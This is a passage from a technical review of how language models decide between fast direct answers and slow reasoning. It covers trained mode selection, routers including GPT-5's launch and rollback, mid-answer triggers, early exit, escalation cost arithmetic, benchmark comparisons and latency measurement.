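On 11 tasks with images and text, the 4-billion-parameter version averaged 71.6 while using reasoning on 52 percent of the questions. A model trained to reason every time scored 70.7. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 72.2 while reasoning on 38 percent of the questions, compared with 71.9 for reasoning every time. That 0.3-point difference is no larger than the usual variation between test runs late in training. Both versions lost almost five points in mathematics but made up for it on more general questions, so skipping reasoning did some harm that the average doesn't show.

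### When direct answers contain the reasoning

A model can choose direct mode and then write its reasoning in the answer. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B only in direct mode, rewarding correct answers. Its accuracy on AIME problems rose from 17 to 43 percent, but its answers grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. Expressions such as "wait" and "let me check" became ten times as common.

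The model's internal activity had also moved towards its thinking mode. When Zhu and colleagues restored the original values of the small part of that activity that best separates the two modes, 75 percent of the improvement disappeared. They conclude that training mostly reactivated reasoning skills the model already had in thinking mode.

Zhang and colleagues checked AdaptThink for this problem and found little of it. In the larger model, the share of direct answers containing words such as "Wait" rose from 0.9 to 4.2 percent. But AdaptThink's bonus depends only on the first token, so the model gets it even if the direct answer is long. In Xu and colleagues' tests, even a model that always used direct mode wrote more than 10,000 tokens per AIME problem. So the share of direct answers can be a poor measure of the computation saved.

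### Does the model recognise difficulty or subject?

All these models think more often on harder tests:

| Method | Easier test | Thinking (%) | Harder test | Thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptThink, 7B | GSM8K | 0.4 | AIME 2024 | 93.7 |
| Thinkless, 1.5B | GSM8K | 13.3 | AIME 2024 | 100 |
| CPAS and LAGR, 7B | MATH-500 | 22.4 | AIME 2024 | 87.5 |
| AdaThinking-E, 7B | ChartQA | 24.3 | OCR-Reasoning | 61.9 |

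Within a single test, MATH-500, the model in *When2Think* (2026) chose to think on about 20 percent of the easiest problems and over 70 percent of the hardest. But hard problems also tend to look different from easy ones. An AIME problem doesn't read like a school word problem, so a model could produce these figures by recognising the style rather than judging the difficulty.

Comparing models of different ability on the same questions is a better test. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the 3-billion-parameter model thought more often than the 7-billion one once *γ* reached 0.25, as expected given its weaker direct answers. With AdaptThink, the smaller model thought less on AIME, skipping the trace on 40 percent of the problems, compared with 6 percent for the larger one. This is probably because it couldn't solve many of them in either mode, and the bonus still makes skipping worthwhile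 when both accuracies are zero. So AdaptThink learns which problems thinking helps with, and these aren't always the hard ones.

Li and colleagues' results for MATH500 allow a rough check of whether a model picks the right questions to think about, which these overall rates don't show. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 67.2 percent when forced to answer directly and 78.2 percent when forced to think. When it chose for itself, it scored 76.8 percent with 1,003 tokens per answer. Choosing at random with the same average number of tokens would give about 73 percent, so the model's choices added about four points. But on a set of Olympiad problems, random choice would give about 36.2 percent and the model scored 35.8, so its choices there were no better than chance.

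*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence of misleading cues. The researchers trained models on school maths problems with solutions in either ordinary language or Python code. When each problem came with only one kind of solution, the model became confident about which kind to use for a new problem, although nothing in the training problems explained the choice. Its preferences stayed more balanced when each problem came with both kinds. In a separate path-finding task on a network, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could change the model's choice of path.

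These experiments suggest starting training with examples of both direct and thinking mode for the same questions, although they did not train models to choose between the two. Thinkless, Xu and colleagues' method and AdaThinking-E all start this way. ADaPT's first stage shows only long reasoning for questions that the base model usually gets wrong, which could teach the model to associate those questions' subject or wording with thinking. Even with balanced examples, reinforcement learning can reward the model for relying on any surface feature that happens to predict which mode works.

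### Unfamiliar tasks

AdaptThink trained two models only on mathematics, so Zhang and colleagues also tested them on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Both models answered about 16 percent of the questions directly. Responses were 32 percent shorter for the larger model and 39 percent shorter for the smaller, and neither model lost accuracy.

It made sense for the larger model to think more often on MMLU, because the original version scored 12 points lower there in direct mode than with thinking. But the original also scored almost 10 points lower in direct mode on MATH500, where the trained model skipped the trace 77 percent of the time. Since thinking helped about as much on both tests, MMLU's unfamiliar format or subjects may have made the model think more. Both sizes also skipped the trace equally often on MMLU, which is odd because the larger one was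 far more accurate.

Xu and colleagues tested their maths-trained model on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model answered 31 percent of them directly and scored 50.4 percent, while thinking on every question scored 47.5 percent and used twice as many tokens. Before reinforcement learning, the same model answered 44 percent directly and scored 41.8 percent, almost exactly what choosing between the modes at random would give. This improvement is the best sign that the training carries over to new subjects, though it may also reflect better answers within each mode.

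A model can also stop using a learned strategy on new problems that look the same. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) describes a model that learned to work backwards from a function's output to its input, and solved about 90 percent of one kind of training problem. On harder problems in the same format, it went back to guessing whole inputs one by one. The experiment studied how the model reasoned, but a learned choice of whether to reason could fail in the same way.

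## How do routers and mid-answer triggers switch modes, and which method works best?

AdaptThink and similar methods retrain a model so that it picks its own mode. Developers can also leave the model unchanged and have the software around it make the choice. A router chooses a mode before the answer begins. A trigger starts longer reasoning partway through a quick answer if something in it suggests it may be wrong.

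### Routing before the answer

*HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares several router designs, which differ in the information they use. HDFlow applies fixed rules about how complex a question looks. Self-Route trains a small classifier on the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that its layers compute as it processes the question. The model has to process the question anyway, so getting these numbers takes almost no extra computation.

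Ning and colleagues built a router that uses the model itself to estimate how hard a problem is. In a direct-mode call limited to 256 tokens, the model outputs a label: think, answer directly, or think within a budget of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. If the software can't read the label, it defaults to thinking.

To train a router, a developer can run each practice problem in every mode and label it with the mode that answered correctly using the least compute. The router then learns to predict that label from the question. The labels depend on which problems are hard for the model being used, so the router may choose the wrong mode for that model's successor.

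### What happened to OpenAI's GPT-5 router

Routing reached a mass audience on August 7, 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT. GPT-5 combined a fast model, a reasoning model and a router. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the router considered the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on data about when users switched models by hand, which responses they preferred, and whether answers were correct. The first two signals depend on users noticing bad answers, and users may miss errors in a quick, fluent answer.

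GPT-5's router failed on launch day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the "autoswitcher" was down for part of the day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). He promised to adjust how the router chose, show which model was answering, and make it easier to turn on thinking manually.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle auto fast and thinking modes* reports that some users also found the routing opaque and suspected OpenAI of using it to send costly requests to cheaper models. In *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, the computer scientist Jiaxuan You told Goldman (2025) that the router might send parts of one request to different models, whose answers could then contradict each other, though he could not confirm this. A startup founder in the same article said that routing feels broken when it fails.

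Five days after the launch, OpenAI let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking. It then gradually withdrew automatic switching, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record:

- In December 2025, OpenAI removed it for people on the free plan and the cheap Go plan. They now got the fast model unless they selected Thinking.
- In March 2026, it moved the Auto option for paying users into a configuration menu.
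- In September 2026, it retired automatic switching to reasoning for the Plus and Pro plans. ChatGPT can still switch models for safety reasons.

Business customers kept the feature for longer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models limits* still listed Auto in mid-2026.

The router did get more people to use reasoning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which relays reporting by WIRED, the share rose from under 1 percent to 7 percent among free users, and from 7 to 24 percent among Plus subscribers. But a source told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users. OpenAI said it made the December change to give users more choice. OpenAI published no figures on how often the router chose well, so its retirement is better evidence of what users would accept than of how accurately a router can judge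 difficulty.

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI used the router not only to judge difficulty but also to send messages that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models. After an update in October, the router sent them to the fast model instead, because that model now handled them equally well and replied sooner.

### Switching after the answer has begun

Once the model has begun to answer, one common signal of doubt is token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Ning and colleagues calculate it from the 20 likeliest tokens:

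*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + … + *p*₂₀ ln *p*₂₀) / ln 20,

where the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*₂₀ are scaled to add up to 1. *H* is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when all 20 tokens are equally likely.

Suppose a model is answering the bat-and-ball question directly and has reached the price, where only "10" and "5" have any real chance:

| Probability of "10" | Probability of "5" | Entropy |
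|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0.02 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.07 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.23 |

For Qwen3.5, Ning and colleagues set the threshold at 0.10, so a 90–10 split counts as uncertain and a 95–5 split does not. If the model gives the wrong price a 99 percent probability, it therefore won't switch to long reasoning. De Neys's model of human thinking has the same gap, because a tempting answer doesn't start deliberation unless another answer competes with it.

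The system switches to thinking mode if at least three tokens, or more than 5 percent of the answer, exceed the threshold. The percentage matters only for answers shorter than 40 tokens. In longer answers, any three uncertain tokens trigger the switch, even though some may have nothing to do with the solution. For example, a model can assign similar probabilities to "so" and "therefore" but a high probability to the number that follows.

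A second version looks for telltale phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". Its list also includes "in other words" and "perhaps", which often appear in sound explanations.

Both of these versions wait for the complete direct answer. If the trigger fires, they start again in thinking mode, so the model generates two full answers. In principle, a system could instead switch at the first sign of trouble and keep what the model has written.

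### Stopping early

The reverse approach starts in thinking mode and stops reasoning once the model seems to have an answer. *DEER* (dynamic early exit in reasoning) is a well-known example. *The Zero-Step Thinking* explains that DEER detects points where a reasoning trace changes direction, such as at the word "Wait". At each point, it has the model produce a trial answer and averages the probabilities of that answer's tokens. The reasoning continues unless the average exceeds a threshold.

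Suppose the threshold is 0.85 and the trial answer is "5 cents". If the model gives "5" a probability of 0.60 and "cents" 0.99, the average is about 0.80 and the model keeps reasoning. If the probability of "5" rises to 0.97, the average is 0.98 and it stops. But averaging can hide doubt about the number. With "5" at only 0.72, the model would still stop, because the 0.99 for "cents" lifts the average above 0.85.

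Other methods stop when the entropy of the trial answer falls below a threshold, or train a small network to predict from the hidden states whether the current answer is correct.

Models also tend to be too confident in their trial answers. DEER's developers noticed this with Qwen3 and added a condition that the model must also produce the marker that ends its reasoning after the trial answer. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) tested the two conditions separately on MATH-500. The model had learned in training when to write the marker, and stopping on the marker alone gave higher accuracy than stopping on confidence alone.

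In tests by Ning and colleagues, DEER reduced Qwen3.5-9B's total token use by only 1.1 percent. Token use fell 9 percent on MATH500 but rose 13 percent on the harder AIME problems.

### When escalation saves money

Suppose a fast attempt costs *f*, checking it costs *v*, and a slow answer costs *s*. Every request pays for the fast attempt and the check, and a share *p* then pays for the slow answer as well. The average cost is

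*f* + *v* + *ps*.

This is less than the cost of always using the slow mode when *f* + *v* + *ps* < *s*, or

*p* < 1 − (*f* + *v*)/*s*.

For *f* = 1, *v* = 0.25 and *s* = 5, the limit on escalation is 75 percent of requests. If the system escalates 40 percent, the average cost is 3.25, which is 35 percent less than always using the slow mode. If it escalates 90 percent, the average cost is 5.75, which is more than the slow mode's 5. The same calculation applies at each step if a system moves up through several effort levels.

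*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports a real case close to this example. It paired a small and a large reward model, which score other models' answers. The large one used about five times as much computation, so the limit was 80 percent. Escalating 58.6 percent of the problems matched the large model's accuracy and saved 20.3 percent of the computation. Escalating only 25.3 percent saved 52.5 percent and still closed 84 percent of the accuracy gap between the two models. In a second pair, both models used the same amount of computation, so the limit was zero and escalation could not save any.

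The rule assumes that slow answers cost the same on escalated requests as on others, but escalated requests are probably harder and need longer traces. If a slow answer costs 6 on escalated requests and 5 on average, the limit in the first example falls from 75 to 62.5 percent.

The slow mode may also be less accurate on those requests than it is overall. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) tested a cheap model on 1,319 GSM8K questions, with a stronger model taking over when a check rejected the answer. The stronger model did worse on the rejected questions, so using its overall accuracy would have predicted a combined score of 98.92 percent, about a point above the actual 97.95. The stronger model alone scored 97.88 percent. The combination cost 2.19 times less than the stronger model alone, or 2.70 times less if the cost of the checks is left out.

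To decide which requests to escalate, a developer also has to put a price on accuracy. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) derives the condition for the best confidence threshold:

slow accuracy − fast accuracy = *λ* × cost of the slow answer,

where both accuracies are for requests right at the threshold and *λ* is the accuracy that one more unit of cost has to buy. If *λ* is 4 percentage points and the slow answer costs 5, the system should escalate when the slow mode is at least 20 points more likely to be right. The fast attempt's cost doesn't appear, because the system has already spent it. SOFAI's metacognitive module makes much the same comparison.

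So the system depends heavily on how well it detects its own doubtful answers. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), the best model to put first was Llama 3.1 405B. It was less accurate on its own than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B, but it was better at judging whether its answers were correct.

A system can satisfy the rule and still not be worth its cost, because the rule compares it only with the expensive option. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) also compared a system with the cheap option alone. A cheap checker called Jev judged whether sources supported a claim, and sent 29.9 percent of claims to a leading language model. The combined system cost 61 times as much as Jev alone and raised accuracy by 0.83 points, well within the margin of error. It seemed to approve fewer unsupported claims (19.2 percent compared with 23.2), though only one of two statistical tests confirmed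 this.

### HRBench's comparison

Most developers test their switching method on their own choice of model and problems, which makes the published results hard to compare. Ning and colleagues therefore ran three strategies under the same conditions:

- **Prompted choice:** a system prompt tells the model to judge the difficulty and reason as much as it needs to.
- **Routing:** the model first labels the problem, as described above.
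- **Triggers:** the model answers directly, then starts again in thinking mode if the entropy or a phrase signals doubt.

They used six models and five tests: two in mathematics, one in science (GPQA) and two in programming. With Qwen3.5-9B and no extra training, accuracy in percent and average tokens per answer were as follows:

| Method | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces | Reported average | Tokens |
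|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always thinking | 85.0 | 70.0 | 54.5 | 21.6 | 23.5 | 40.9 | 16.4k |
| Always direct | 86.8 | 53.3 | 53.0 | 35.9 | 32.8 | 42.4 | 5.5k |
| Prompted choice | 85.4 | 80.0 | 63.1 | 29.9 | 29.5 | 47.6 | 12.4k |
| Routing | 85.8 | 73.3 | 52.0 | 29.9 | 29.2 | 44.1 | 14.3k |
| Phrase trigger | 86.2 | 60.0 | 52.5 | 37.1 | 35.8 | 44.3 | 18.2k |
| Entropy trigger | 84.8 | 63.3 | 55.6 | 43.1 | 32.2 | 45.8 | 21.2k |

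Each reported average is about ten points lower than the mean of the five scores in its row, so always thinking actually averages 50.9 percent. Because the error is the same for every method, the differences between them still hold.

Ning and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best trade-off between accuracy and token use, that routing saves a moderate number of tokens without losing accuracy, and that triggers raise accuracy but use more tokens.

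The entropy trigger used so many tokens because its threshold was so sensitive that the system almost always ran both modes. A direct answer averaged 5.5k tokens and a thinking answer 16.4k, and measuring entropy adds no tokens. Under the escalation rule, the trigger therefore saves tokens only if it escalates less than 1 − 5.5/16.4, or about 66 percent, of problems. The system actually averaged 21.2k tokens, which is what it would use if it escalated about 96 percent of problems and each used the usual number of tokens. On AIME, it escalated all 30.

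### Were the thinking answers cut off?

Direct mode beat thinking by 14 points on LiveCodeBench and 9 on Codeforces, even though competitive programming usually benefits from reasoning. Each answer, including the reasoning trace, was limited to 32,768 tokens, so a model still reasoning at that point would never submit a program.

One existing method in the comparison helps test this explanation by capping the reasoning at 16,384 tokens, which leaves room for an answer. The cap raised thinking mode's score from 21.6 to 43.7 percent on LiveCodeBench and from 23.5 to 35.2 percent on Codeforces, but barely changed it on the other three tests. DEER, which also ends some reasoning traces early, scored 37.1 percent on LiveCodeBench and 37.2 percent on Codeforces, both well above thinking without a cap. Ning and colleagues don't report how many answers hit the overall token limit, but unfinished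 answers are probably the main reason thinking did so badly on code.

Always thinking is therefore a weak baseline. With the cap, its average accuracy was 47.6 percent, the same as for prompted choice. But the cap saved no tokens, so prompted choice still used fewer.

The cut-offs may also have inflated the entropy trigger's score. It sent nearly every LiveCodeBench problem to thinking mode but scored twice as high as using thinking mode from the start. Ning and colleagues attribute this to a "try-then-verify" mechanism, but their system restarts the problem without verifying the first attempt. A difference in how the software handled unfinished answers seems a more likely cause.

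### Does prompting work on other models?

Ning and colleagues write that prompting's advantage "holds robustly". Their results for the other five models don't support that. In the table, the column for always thinking gives average accuracy in percent, with tokens in brackets. The other columns give the change from that baseline, in percentage points of accuracy and, in brackets, in percent of tokens:

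| Model | Always thinking | Always direct | Prompted choice | Routing | Entropy trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 11.8 (26.6k) | +6.9 (−47%) | +1.4 (+10%) | +2.2 (−7%) | +2.3 (+33%) |
| gpt-oss-20B | 36.4 (19.7k) | −11.9 (−96%) | −3.5 (−80%) | −7.2 (−54%) | +0.4 (+4%) |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 51.5 (13.5k) | −24.5 (−93%) | −5.2 (−39%) | −12.3 (−45%) | −7.6 (−26%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 67.4 (3.2k) | −3.7 (−47%) | +7.3 (+3%) | +1.5 (−16%) | +8.4 (+31%) |
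| Kimi-K2.5 | 73.9 (8.9k) | −1.6 (−73%) | +6.9 (−17%) | +3.9 (−17%) | +0.6 (+16%) |

Prompting lowered accuracy by 3.5 points on gpt-oss-20B and 5.2 points on Seed-OSS-36B. On Qwen3.5-2B and DeepSeek-V3.1, it used more tokens than always thinking. It improved accuracy and saved tokens on only two of the six models, Qwen3.5-9B and Kimi-K2.5. Routing did so on four, and was the only strategy that saved tokens on all six. But it gained less than prompting on the larger models, and it lowered accuracy by 12.3 points on Seed-OSS-36B.

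The two models that lost accuracy, gpt-oss and Seed-OSS, each wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens in direct mode or at the lowest setting, and scored far below their own thinking modes. Choosing direct mode on these models means giving up reasoning, so misjudging a question's difficulty hurts accuracy. The other four models wrote much longer direct answers. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 12,800 tokens on AIME, which must include a good deal of written working. These four rarely give up reasoning in direct mode, so a wrong choice does little harm.

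The wording of a prompt can also raise accuracy without any choice of mode. Budget-Guidance states the same modest token budget for every question. On Qwen3.5-9B, it averaged 51.4 percent accuracy and saved 24 percent of the tokens. That was almost four points more accurate than prompted choice, with about the same token use. The model often exceeded the budget, averaging 6,500 tokens on MATH500 when told to use 512, but stating a budget evidently still helped. The most accurate method, RASC, reached 53.4 percent by generating up to eight answers and favouring the one they agreed on, but it used five times as many tokens as always thinking.

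### What training added

Ning and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B for each strategy in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had it imitate the shortest correct attempt at each problem. DPO trained it to prefer that attempt to longer or wrong ones. GRPO used the reward

correctness × [1 + 0.5 × max(0, 1 − *t*/*t*_ref)],

where *t* is the number of tokens used and *t*_ref is the number that always thinking would use. A correct answer with a quarter of the usual tokens earns 1.375, and a wrong answer earns nothing, however short it is. For routing, the training changed only the router. The results were:

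| Strategy | No training | SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted choice | 47.6 (12.4k) | 47.8 (10.4k) | 48.3 (9.7k) | 47.9 (8.5k) |
| Routing | 44.1 (14.3k) | 44.5 (9.9k) | 44.8 (8.0k) | 44.6 (5.0k) |
| Entropy trigger | 45.8 (21.2k) | 44.7 (16.0k) | 45.2 (14.9k) | 44.9 (14.1k) |

Training mostly reduced token use. It changed accuracy by about one point or less, and accuracy fell slightly for the trigger. The GRPO-trained router looks most impressive, since it used 65 percent fewer tokens than the untrained router and slightly fewer than always answering directly.

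The router's advantage in accuracy over direct mode, 44.6 percent compared with 42.4, comes almost entirely from AIME, where it solved six more of the 30 problems. Direct mode did better on both programming tests. On AIME, the router averaged 7,100 tokens, while direct answers averaged 12,800 and thinking answers 23,100. The underlying model was the same, so the router could hardly have used so few tokens by choosing between those two modes. It may have relied on its third option, a short thinking budget, but Ning and colleagues don't report how often it did. If so, the saving came more from limiting how long the model reasoned than from deciding which problems needed reasoning.

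## How long does slow thinking take, and what can be done when time is short?

A reasoning trace delays the answer because the model has to write the whole trace first. In a chat, an extra minute may only be annoying. For a robot or a program that plays a fast game, the situation can change within that minute, so a choice that was right when the model started may be wrong when it finishes.

### Four ways to measure the wait

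Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* defines four measures. The company, which tests AI models independently, applies them every six hours and sends the same requests to every model:

- Time to first token is the wait from sending a request to receiving the first token of any kind.
- Time to first answer token is the wait until the answer itself begins, including any reasoning before it.
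- Output speed is the number of tokens per second, counting both reasoning and answer.
- End-to-end time runs from sending the request to receiving the last token.

Time to first token can mislead because it depends on whether a company reveals the reasoning. Suppose two models each reason for a minute before answering. One company sends the reasoning tokens as the model writes them, so the first token arrives almost at once. The other hides the reasoning, so the first token arrives a minute later, when the answer starts. The first model looks hundreds of times faster, although both users wait equally long for an answer. Time to first answer token is about a minute for both models.

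A simple formula gives the total:

total time = queue + prompt tokens ÷ reading speed + (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) ÷ output speed.

The queue is the wait before a server starts on a request. With no queue, a model that reads 10,000 tokens per second and writes 100 per second takes 0.2 seconds to read a 2,000-token prompt, 60 seconds to write 6,000 reasoning tokens and 3 seconds to write a 300-token answer. The answer starts after about 60 seconds and ends after 63.2. In direct mode, without the reasoning, it would start after about 0.2 seconds and end after 3.2.

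Almost all of the wait comes from generating the reasoning. Doubling the speed at which the server processes input would save a tenth of a second, while doubling the speed at which it generates text would save more than half a minute.

The formula needs the speed at which the model writes once it has started. Since November 2026, Artificial Analysis has calculated speed differently, dividing the number of tokens by the total request time, including the initial wait. This makes short replies look slower. With a queue of 3 seconds, the long reply in the example would be measured at 95 tokens per second and the direct reply at 48, although the server writes 100 tokens per second in both cases.

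### Waiting times in late 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which GPT-6.2 Astra has since replaced, has five effort levels. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gave these figures in late November 2026:

| Effort level | Seconds to first answer token | Output speed (tokens per second) | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.07 | 49 | 3.1 |
| Medium | 5.91 | 46 | 6.6 |
| High | 36.70 | 48 | 8.0 |
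| Extra-high | 96.50 | 47 | 9.4 |
| Max | 200.35 | 45 | 19.2 |

The answer starts 65 times later at max effort than at low effort, but the output speed hardly changes, so the model must be writing far more before it answers. At 45 tokens per second, it can write about 9,000 tokens in 200 seconds.

The last column covers the tasks in the company's Intelligence Index, many of which require the model to use tools over several steps. Its figures rise only sixfold from low to max. The two kinds of figure come from different sets of requests, so they aren't interchangeable.

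At max effort, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 takes 198.15 seconds to start an answer, almost exactly as long as Astra, but it needs 41.5 minutes per task, more than twice as long as Astra. Among the fastest models on Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite starts its answer after 4.57 seconds and needs 1.6 minutes per task. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* lists 0.6 minutes per task for GPT-6 Luna at low effort.

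These figures change over time. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* listed 214.40 seconds for the same model at the same setting less than three weeks before the figures in the table. Each figure is an average over the previous five days. It combines results for prompts of about 1,000 to 100,000 tokens with results for longer agentic tasks, and it includes the network delay to one data centre region in the United States.

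Until November 3, 2026, Artificial Analysis estimated time to first answer token from a model's output speed and average number of reasoning tokens. It now times each request, so earlier figures, such as the 2.27 seconds given for low effort in the company's *Claude Fable 5.1*, are not strictly comparable with the new ones.

A slide at the AI Engineer World's Fair in 2025 already showed a gap between fast and slow models. GPT-4.1 took 4.7 seconds to complete a 500-token answer, while the reasoning model o4-mini at high effort took over 40 seconds.

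### Why tokens, price, arithmetic and time come apart

The number of reasoning tokens is often the best available measure of the wait, the bill and the amount of computing, but several things can change any of these without changing the token count, or the reverse.

**Tokens differ between models** because each developer's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, cuts it differently. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* explains that prices and output speeds normally refer to a model's own tokens. Two models listed at 100 tokens per second can therefore take different amounts of time to write the same text. If one tokenizer cuts a trace into 6,000 tokens and the other cuts it into 7,500, the first model takes 60 seconds and the second takes 75.

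**A model's price per token is a poor guide to its cost per task.** Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. On the Intelligence Index, Astra at max effort cost $6.24 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $10.85, largely because Fable wrote about twice as many tokens. Prices can also change when the computation doesn't. In September 2026, Anthropic cut the price of input that its servers had already processed and stored from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens. This saved about $1.40 per task on Fable 5.1, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), but did not make answers arrive sooner.

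**The same amount of arithmetic can take very different amounts of time.** A model does roughly as much arithmetic to read a token as to write one, so in the worked example, reading the prompt takes about a third as much arithmetic as writing the reasoning trace. But it takes only a three-hundredth of the time, because the server reads the prompt's tokens in parallel.

**Long prompts also add delay.** In a standard transformer, the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the prompt more than doubles the arithmetic. The research group Epoch AI measured time to first token with reasoning switched off. For GPT-6 Sol, it estimates about 1.3 seconds with a prompt of 50,000 tokens and 17.4 seconds with 850,000. Reading is still much faster than writing. In the extra 16 seconds, a model writing at Astra's speed of about 47 tokens per second would produce only about 760 tokens.

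The formula assumes a fixed reading speed, which fits some models better than others. For GPT-5.6 Terra, adding 10,000 tokens to a prompt lengthened the wait by 0.071 seconds when the prompt already had 100,000 tokens, and by 0.216 seconds when it had a million. For Claude Sonnet 5, the increase was 0.129 seconds in both cases, probably because Anthropic uses a design in which fewer layers attend to all the earlier tokens. OpenAI doubles its input price for prompts of more than 272,000 tokens, but the wait doesn't jump at that length.

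A long context can slow writing as well, because the chip has to fetch the stored results for all earlier tokens from memory each time it writes a new one. Those results also take up memory that the server could have used for other customers' requests.

**Larger batches lower the cost of each token, but each customer may wait longer.** A server usually runs many requests through the model together, so it can load the model's weights from memory once for the whole batch and produce more tokens in total. A company could look faster in a test by putting the tester's requests in a small batch. Artificial Analysis forbids this, and checks its results against those from test accounts that look like ordinary customers' accounts.

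**Speculative decoding does extra computation to produce an answer sooner.** A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks the whole draft in one pass. If the large model accepts only the first three tokens of a four-token draft, it replaces the fourth with its own choice, so that pass still produces four tokens. The computation used to draft and check rejected tokens is wasted. The time saved depends on how predictable the text is, so output speed varies with the kind of writing the user asks for.

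Customers can sometimes choose a faster service. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists Claude Opus 5 at 52.8 tokens per second, with a fast mode about 2.5 times as quick. Writing 6,000 reasoning tokens would take 114 seconds at the standard speed and about 45 in fast mode.

**Tool calls take time without producing tokens.** If a model writes a short command that starts four minutes of tests, the user has to wait those four minutes too. Artificial Analysis leaves this time out of its minutes per task, so its figures cover only the model's part of the user's wait.

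OpenAI included more of that wait when it simulated delays in OSWorld 2.0, a test in which a model operates a computer. The newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 72.6 percent and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes. Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much, however (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Even 40 minutes is a long time for a job on a computer, and small waits between clicks add up. OpenAI also sped up the software through which its models operate a computer, which shortens the wait without changing the reasoning.

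### Thinking in parallel

A developer who can afford it can have the model make several attempts at once, paying for all of them but waiting only as long as the longest one takes.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem, using 4,000, 5,000, 6,000 and 9,000 tokens, at 100 tokens per second. Running them one after another takes 240 seconds, while running them in parallel takes 90 seconds and uses the same 24,000 tokens. If the first three agree, the software can stop after 60 seconds and cancel the fourth, which has written 6,000 tokens by then. This uses 21,000 tokens in total, three and a half times as many as a single 6,000-token attempt, which would take just as long. On a busy server, the parallel attempts may also slow each other down.

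Parallel attempts don't shorten any single chain of reasoning. If each step depends on the previous one, as in the list of instructions for rearranging five balls, four models take as long as one. Splitting the work saves time only when the parts are independent, and GPT-5.6's Ultra setting does this by giving such parts to subagents. Unlike parallel attempts, extra loops in a looped transformer add to the wait but not to the token count.

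### Running a fast and a slow process together

Routers and triggers use one mode at a time, so the user still has to wait whenever the slow mode runs. Another option is to run both modes at once, with a fast process that responds and a slow one that plans.

*Agents Thinking Fast and Slow* (Christakopoulou, Mourad and Matarić, 2024), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes such a design for conversation. A "Talker" writes the replies, while a "Reasoner" plans, calls tools and updates the system's record of the situation. The paper compares the two to Kahneman's System 1 and System 2. In its example of a sleep coach, the Talker could ask a user about bedtime habits while the Reasoner is still working out a plan for better sleep. The user waits less, but the Talker may give advice that the finished plan contradicts.

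Robots need the split more urgently because a hand closing around a cup has to adjust many times a second, while a large model that interprets camera images and spoken instructions can't run that often. Figure's Helix, from 2025, controls the upper body of a humanoid robot down to the individual fingers. Its slow part updates 7 to 9 times a second, and its fast part sends commands to the joints 200 times a second, so the robot makes more than 20 small adjustments for each new interpretation of the scene. NVIDIA's GR00T N1, from the same year, divides the work the same way, at about 10 and 120 updates a second.

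Figure and NVIDIA also call these parts System 2 and System 1, but "slow" here means about a tenth of a second. A language model that writes 100 tokens per second would produce only ten tokens in that time. The slow part of Helix outputs a list of numbers rather than a reasoning trace, and the fast part turns those numbers into movement.

Newer systems add longer planning. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* (2026) pairs a model that controls the robot's movements with a separate reasoning model that makes multi-step plans. The company also offers a smaller movement model that runs on the robot itself, so its commands don't have to cross a network.

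### Games that don't wait

Most tests of language models pause while the model thinks. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces three games that don't. In Freeway, the player has to cross eight lanes of traffic and returns to the start if hit by a car. In Snake, the player steers a growing snake towards apples that appear and then vanish. In Overcooked, the player makes soup with a partner who acts independently.

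The games use tokens as a clock, so the results don't depend on the hardware. Each game advances one step every 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. If the model hasn't chosen a move by then, the game makes one for it. In Freeway and Snake, the player keeps moving in the same direction, and in Overcooked it stands still.

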